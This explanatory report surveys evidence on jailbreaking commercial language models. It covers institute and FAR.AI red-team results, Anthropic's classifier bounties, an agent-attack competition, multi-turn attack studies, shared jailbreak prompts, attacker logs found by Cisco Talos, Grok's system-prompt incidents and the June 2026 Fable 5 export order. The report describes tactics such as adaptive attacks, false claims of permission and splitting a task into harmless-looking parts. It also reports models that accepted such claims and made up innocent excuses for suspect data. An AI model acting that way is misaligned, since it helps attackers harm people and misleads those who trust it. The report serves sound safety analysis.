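Davies calls the time needed to develop an attack a rough measure of how well a model is protected. Attackers gain experience and build better tools, so a model that takes an hour to break today may be better protected than one that took an hour two years ago. The time also depends on the team's skill, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

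Experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. When Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested the same model at the end of June 2026, they found no universal jailbreak in any domain.

The results are compatible because the attackers worked differently. FAR.AI prepared its candidate attacks in advance and excluded those that adapt to the target's responses. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. AISI's experts adapt their attacks, and in February 2026 the institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI lists that method among those it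 excluded.

An independent study of Claude also suggests that adaptation matters. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Franco, 2026) ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks and stopped nearly all fixed attempts to disguise a request. The successes came mainly from attacks that kept adjusting. A panel of three models rechecked every apparent success, which reduces false alarms but can't recover successes that the first judge missed.

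The institute can also have privileged access. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It also let the testers read its safety monitors' reasoning and switched off some protections so that they could attack the others separately. This help makes the trials better at finding weaknesses, but a criminal would have none of it and may need more hours than the trials recorded.

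Timing may matter too. The institute reports its findings to developers so they can fix the problems, and OpenAI may have blocked the GPT-5.5 jailbreak before FAR.AI began its test. Even if it had not, 1,500 fixed candidates could easily have missed a jailbreak an expert designed for that system.

The institute was still jailbreaking leading models in 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from May, describes experts who got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In another session, they used a program to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for a biological weapon. FAR.AI's null results show that two companies can stop a large set of accessible attacks, but the institute's successes show that their products can still fail against experts with time to adapt.

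### Bounties and the classifiers they test

Anthropic has offered outsiders money to attack its filters. It calls them constitutional classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a written list, or constitution, of permitted and forbidden content. In early 2025 it reported that participants had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests.

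A revised version of the classifier increased refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then opened a demonstration of it to the public, and four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This result doesn't conflict with that of the first trial, because the demonstration was open to far more people and used a different classifier.

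The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic described in January 2026, judges an answer together with the conversation that led to it. A classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. After more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, Anthropic reported strong protection and a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic. Before it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the company said a further bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak.

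Hours of testing measure the effort in a red-team trial better than the number of people who signed up, but the testers' skill also matters. A thousand hours from beginners who all try the same public prompts is a weaker test than a hundred hours from specialists. Someone with a valuable jailbreak may also not report it if the prize is too small. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore good evidence that jailbreaks aren't easy to find, but much weaker evidence that none exist.

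People can also disagree about whether a jailbreak has succeeded. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could discover it.

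The severity of the same output on this scale can change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have scored highly, but one that does so today scores 0, because every security scanner already detects it. This is sensible for estimating harm, but a score of 0 doesn't mean the safeguard worked, since the prompt may have got past the filter just as completely in both cases. It also matters who assigns the scores, because Anthropic has an interest in low scores for jailbreaks of its own products. The draft lets reviewers raise the calculated score but not lower it.

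### A competition with 1.8 million attacks

Public competitions let many people attack many models under the same rules. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Andy Zou and colleagues describe a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK institute. Participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic situations, trying to make them break their operator's rules, such as by revealing private data or making an unauthorised payment. Some of these attacks were prompt injections, so the results are better evidence of how agents behave at work than of whether models will help with weapons.

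Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000 (about 3.3%) succeeded. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 29% chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 97% chance in 100. When the researchers later tried a selection of the strongest attacks on 19 models, nearly all of them broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

The attacks also transferred well between models and tasks, so an operator can't assume that switching to another developer's model will stop an attack. The researchers had selected attacks that worked, so the result shows that an attacker can build a useful collection of attacks, but not that a typical attack transfers.

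More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. AISI found that scores on the GPQA science questions accounted for about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attacks from the competition (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes most of the recent progress to deliberate investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. AISI notes that greater capability can even help an attacker if the model can decode text that a weaker monitor can't.

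### Single messages and longer conversations

Most of the leaderboard's attacks were single messages, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, but real attackers can respond to a refusal. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) compared 15 commercial models on single messages and on conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so benefits when customers believe that the models need extra protection.

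Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and together the models received 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations. Attacks on three models succeeded much more often in conversations than as single prompts.

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

The ranking also changed. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate on single messages, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest in conversation, at 7.89%. All three of Amazon's models did better in conversation than on single messages, and the rate for Nova Lite fell by almost 35 percentage points.

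That fall suggests that the two tests differed in more than length. An attacker who can send several messages can always stop after the first, so with the same requests and opening messages, a conversation should succeed at least as often as a single message. The conversations may have used harder requests or less effective attack methods. Adaptation may therefore not fully explain the differences in the table either.

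The percentages in the last column are shares of attacks, and conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks each. If attacks succeeded independently, Claude's 11.16% would mean at least one success in about 43% of conversations. Successes probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the 43% figure lower.

Switching on reasoning reduced the success rate of attacks in conversation by 45 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast. This setting could matter more than the choice of model, but a customer may not know whether a product has reasoning switched on.

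Conley and Chang tested models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product. Their prompts also covered profanity, hate speech and specialised advice, where a successful attack is usually much less dangerous than in FAR.AI's domains. The study is good evidence that a ranking based on single messages can mislead, but it can't show which product is safest.

### Newer models and the cost of strict filters

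Developers' own tests suggest that some newer models resist jailbreaks better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sol's 59% doesn't necessarily conflict with its perfect result on the leaderboard. OpenAI presents the 59% as evidence about the model's own refusals, while Sol's service also has classifiers that can block what the model would have answered. The prompts also differed. The OpenAI system card for Astra describes retesting the model on jailbreaks from earlier rounds and testing it on new attacks by automated red-teamers. Old jailbreaks are useful for checking that a weakness hasn't returned, but good results on them may not carry over to new attacks.

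FAR.AI plans to add new models to its leaderboard as developers release them. For now, the July results cover older products, because Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

The leaderboard also contains only harmful requests, so a service that refused everything would get a perfect result. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters cautiously at launch and sent blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this affected under 5% of sessions on average.

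The effect on scientists could be much larger. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes tests by Vals AI, an evaluation company, in which Fable 5 scored 93% on the hardest GPQA questions when Opus could answer the blocked ones, but 56% when blocked questions counted as failures. The same change lowered the score across all of the company's tests by only 0.2 points. An average over all users can therefore hide a serious loss for the few who work in a filtered field.

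Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests to leave what it calls a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It widened the margin for Fable 5's cyber filter, which makes harmful requests less likely to get through but stops more legitimate work. Checking who the user is can reduce the amount of legitimate work blocked. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos, the same model as Fable but with fewer restrictions.

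A developer can also change a filter without releasing a new model. In early July 2026, Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale with a classifier that blocked one known jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). FAR.AI ran its test about two weeks later and found that the service blocked every plain biological request. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anyone who wants to know how well the biology safeguards work now would have to rerun the test, even though the model's name hasn't changed.

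## Records and incidents from real use

Evidence about which jailbreaks people use in practice, and what they do with the answers, comes from prompts posted online, logs left on attackers' computers, and incidents that became public. Red-teaming results can't provide this evidence because red-teamers choose their own attacks. The public evidence is also incomplete, because outsiders can't study successful jailbreaks that stay secret.

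### Jailbreaks that people shared online

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from ChatGPT's first year. The prompts came from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had tagged them that way. Three people then labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

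Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks. Of these, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days. They also grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording, which gave 120 groups with fewer than nine prompts and 11 larger ones. The small groups circulated for 42 days on average and the larger ones for 208. They suggest that effective prompts spread further and inspire more variants. That is plausible, but a group with more posts will usually cover a longer period anyway, since the period runs from the first post to the last. People can also keep sharing a prompt after it stops working.

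The researchers tested five prompts from each of the larger groups by combining them with 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They sampled five responses to each combination. The table gives the share of responses that answered the question, for three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023.

| Version | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
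| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column shows that many of the questions needed no jailbreak. In March, GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the plain questions about political lobbying but 90% of those with a jailbreak attached, partly because some jailbreaks gave the model a character with no interest in politics. Jailbreaks made far more difference to questions about illegal activity, raising the share answered from 5% to 52%.

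By November, the model was much less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak prompt attached than one asked plainly. It even refused to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the prompts that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues therefore suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts. Light rewording brought the best success rate back up to 86%, so any such safeguard didn't reliably recognise reworded prompts. A patch can therefore block published jailbreak prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

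The collection contains only prompts that people were willing to post. To avoid detection, some Discord users asked others not to spread their prompts, and one group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The posts also don't show whether anyone used the prompts to do harm, since a hobbyist who enjoys outwitting a chatbot may post the same text as a criminal who wants malware.

### What attackers typed

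Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave prompt logs on the computers that run them. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected logs that attackers had left behind by mistake and published an analysis in August 2026. Most of the time, the attacker simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. Many said they owned the equipment. Others described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Some split a suspicious job into parts that looked harmless. The researchers found no elaborate encoding in the prompts.

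One man was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent", because the recipients had never signed up for the service that the emails mentioned. He then claimed, in a single sentence, that they were former users of his own site. The model accepted this unverified claim, withdrew its objection and made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from elsewhere.

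Refusals sometimes came too late or didn't last. A model helped an operator build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network, and began to resist only after it had delivered the basic functions. By then, the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. In the logs of a Portuguese-speaking operator, the model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. In other sessions, it accepted a short claim of ownership and then attacked passwords. Another attacker gave up arguing with a model that refused and switched to an uncensored one, which needed no jailbreak.

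A claim of permission differs from most of the tactics in the Wharton persuasion experiments because, if true, it can make the request legitimate. A professional hired to test a website might type the same sentence as an attacker, and the model usually can't check the claim. Anthropic therefore had Fable 5's filters block penetration testing and bug-bounty work in general, even for honest professionals, until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

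Talos concludes that the models' safeguards gave little protection. The cases are good evidence that simple claims can work, but not of how often they do, because Talos doesn't report how many logs it examined or what share of requests succeeded. In most cases it also doesn't name the model.

Attackers who get help from a model may also leave longer logs, which researchers are more likely to find. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with an attack. It refuses 900, who give up, and helps 100, who keep using it for weeks. If researchers find 1% of the short logs and 10% of the long ones, they will have nine logs of refusals and ten of the model helping. More than half of the logs they find would show the model helping, although it helped only one person in ten. The method also misses attackers who delete their logs and those whose conversations are stored only on a developer's servers.

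Getting a model's help didn't guarantee a successful attack. The Portuguese-speaking operator's tool tried about 1.9 million passwords without logging in once. Another operator, who wrote notes in French, used AI to turn public research on a software flaw into a tool for stealing credentials. The target list had 9,180 internet hosts, and the recovered files contained data from 54. Talos found no conversation with the AI in that case, so the case is evidence of harm but not of what the operator had to say to get help. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that novices struggled to get beyond building their tools, while skilled attackers benefited much more.

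### Two changes to Grok's instructions

An operator's own prompt can also cause an incident. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who tag it on the social network X, so anyone can see the effects of a faulty prompt.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering posts about baseball, video games and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone, whom it didn't name, had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub and promised stricter review of changes and round-the-clock monitoring.

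xAI said the change concerned one topic, but it affected answers about many others. xAI didn't publish the wording of the edit, so outsiders can't tell whether Grok was instructed to raise the subject everywhere or applied a narrower instruction too widely.

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. The company deleted that line the same day, removed posts and temporarily stopped the bot from replying in text. In an apology on 12 July, xAI said that an update to the code that supplied the bot's instructions had been live for about 16 hours, and that the underlying model had not changed. The instructions it blamed included telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone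 of the post it was answering. xAI said that these had led Grok to echo extremist views in users' posts, and that it had removed the faulty code.

A line about tone gives whoever wrote the post some control over the reply, which is the opposite of what an instruction hierarchy is meant to do. This is probably harmless when the post is friendly. The risk with hostile posts fits the theory of Wolf and colleagues, in which hostile text earlier in a conversation makes further hostile text more likely. xAI said it had identified the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions. That is the right kind of test, but xAI published no rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed.

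Both incidents came to light because Grok's replies were public and shocking. A similar error in a bank's private chatbot might reach only one customer at a time, and a slight political slant might never attract attention. These two incidents at one company show that a small edit can have wide and unexpected effects, but not how often this happens.

### The June 2026 order

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials two days after the release to share a report that its researchers had got past the models' safeguards. At least five other companies also called.

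On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including those in the United States and those among its own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, although the order didn't require it to cut off Americans.

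The government published neither the letter nor its evidence, so most of what is known about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known. It later added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

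Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. Moussouris thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions people ask when defending their own systems. The administration's supporters gave a different account. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the workaround gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

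By Anthropic's account, the technique was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, because it got help that the filters were set to block, even if only as a precaution. No public evidence shows that it was universal. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in July, after Anthropic had patched this technique.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little new. It is weaker evidence about the technique's risk, because the technique might have produced something more dangerous on harder code. Only a test on flaws that require a model as capable as Mythos to find could settle that. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it didn't describe such a test. The technique's rating on Anthropic's severity scale therefore depends heavily on which outputs the assessors examine.

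The dispute ended within three weeks. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed a group of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier that blocks the reported technique. Anthropic says that government researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did rate the original safeguards that highly, the order is harder to explain.

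In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), described as novel the government's claim of authority over a model and over remote access to it. A customer with employees in Canada had already sued to overturn the order.

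Anthropic argued that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, almost all new releases would stop, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. The government had no published threshold to cite in response. The case became public because a large company tested the model and had officials it could contact, whereas a criminal who found the same technique would have had good reason to keep it secret.

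### Claims that outsiders can't check

Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, which Anthropic disputed in June. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* advises caution about a supposed leak of the model's system prompt, since unofficial copies can be incomplete, altered or out of date. In July 2026, Pliny announced a technique said to work on all leading models, but withheld it.

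Others can't measure the success rate of an unpublished jailbreak, though there are good reasons to withhold one. Publishing it would help attackers, and developers would probably patch the exact wording soon afterwards. Even a genuine screenshot shows only that one request succeeded once. To support a claim about all leading models, a jailbreaker would need to publish the same details as any study that reports a success rate. Pliny's record of earlier jailbreaks may make a claim more believable, but it isn't a substitute for those details.

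An independent tester could try the technique in private and publish only the results. The jailbreaker could also report it to the developers, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to do this (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, 2026). They propose borrowing the responsible disclosure rules that security researchers use for software flaws. Anthropic has opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but anyone with a technique that works on every leading model would need to report it to all of the developers before any of them made it public.
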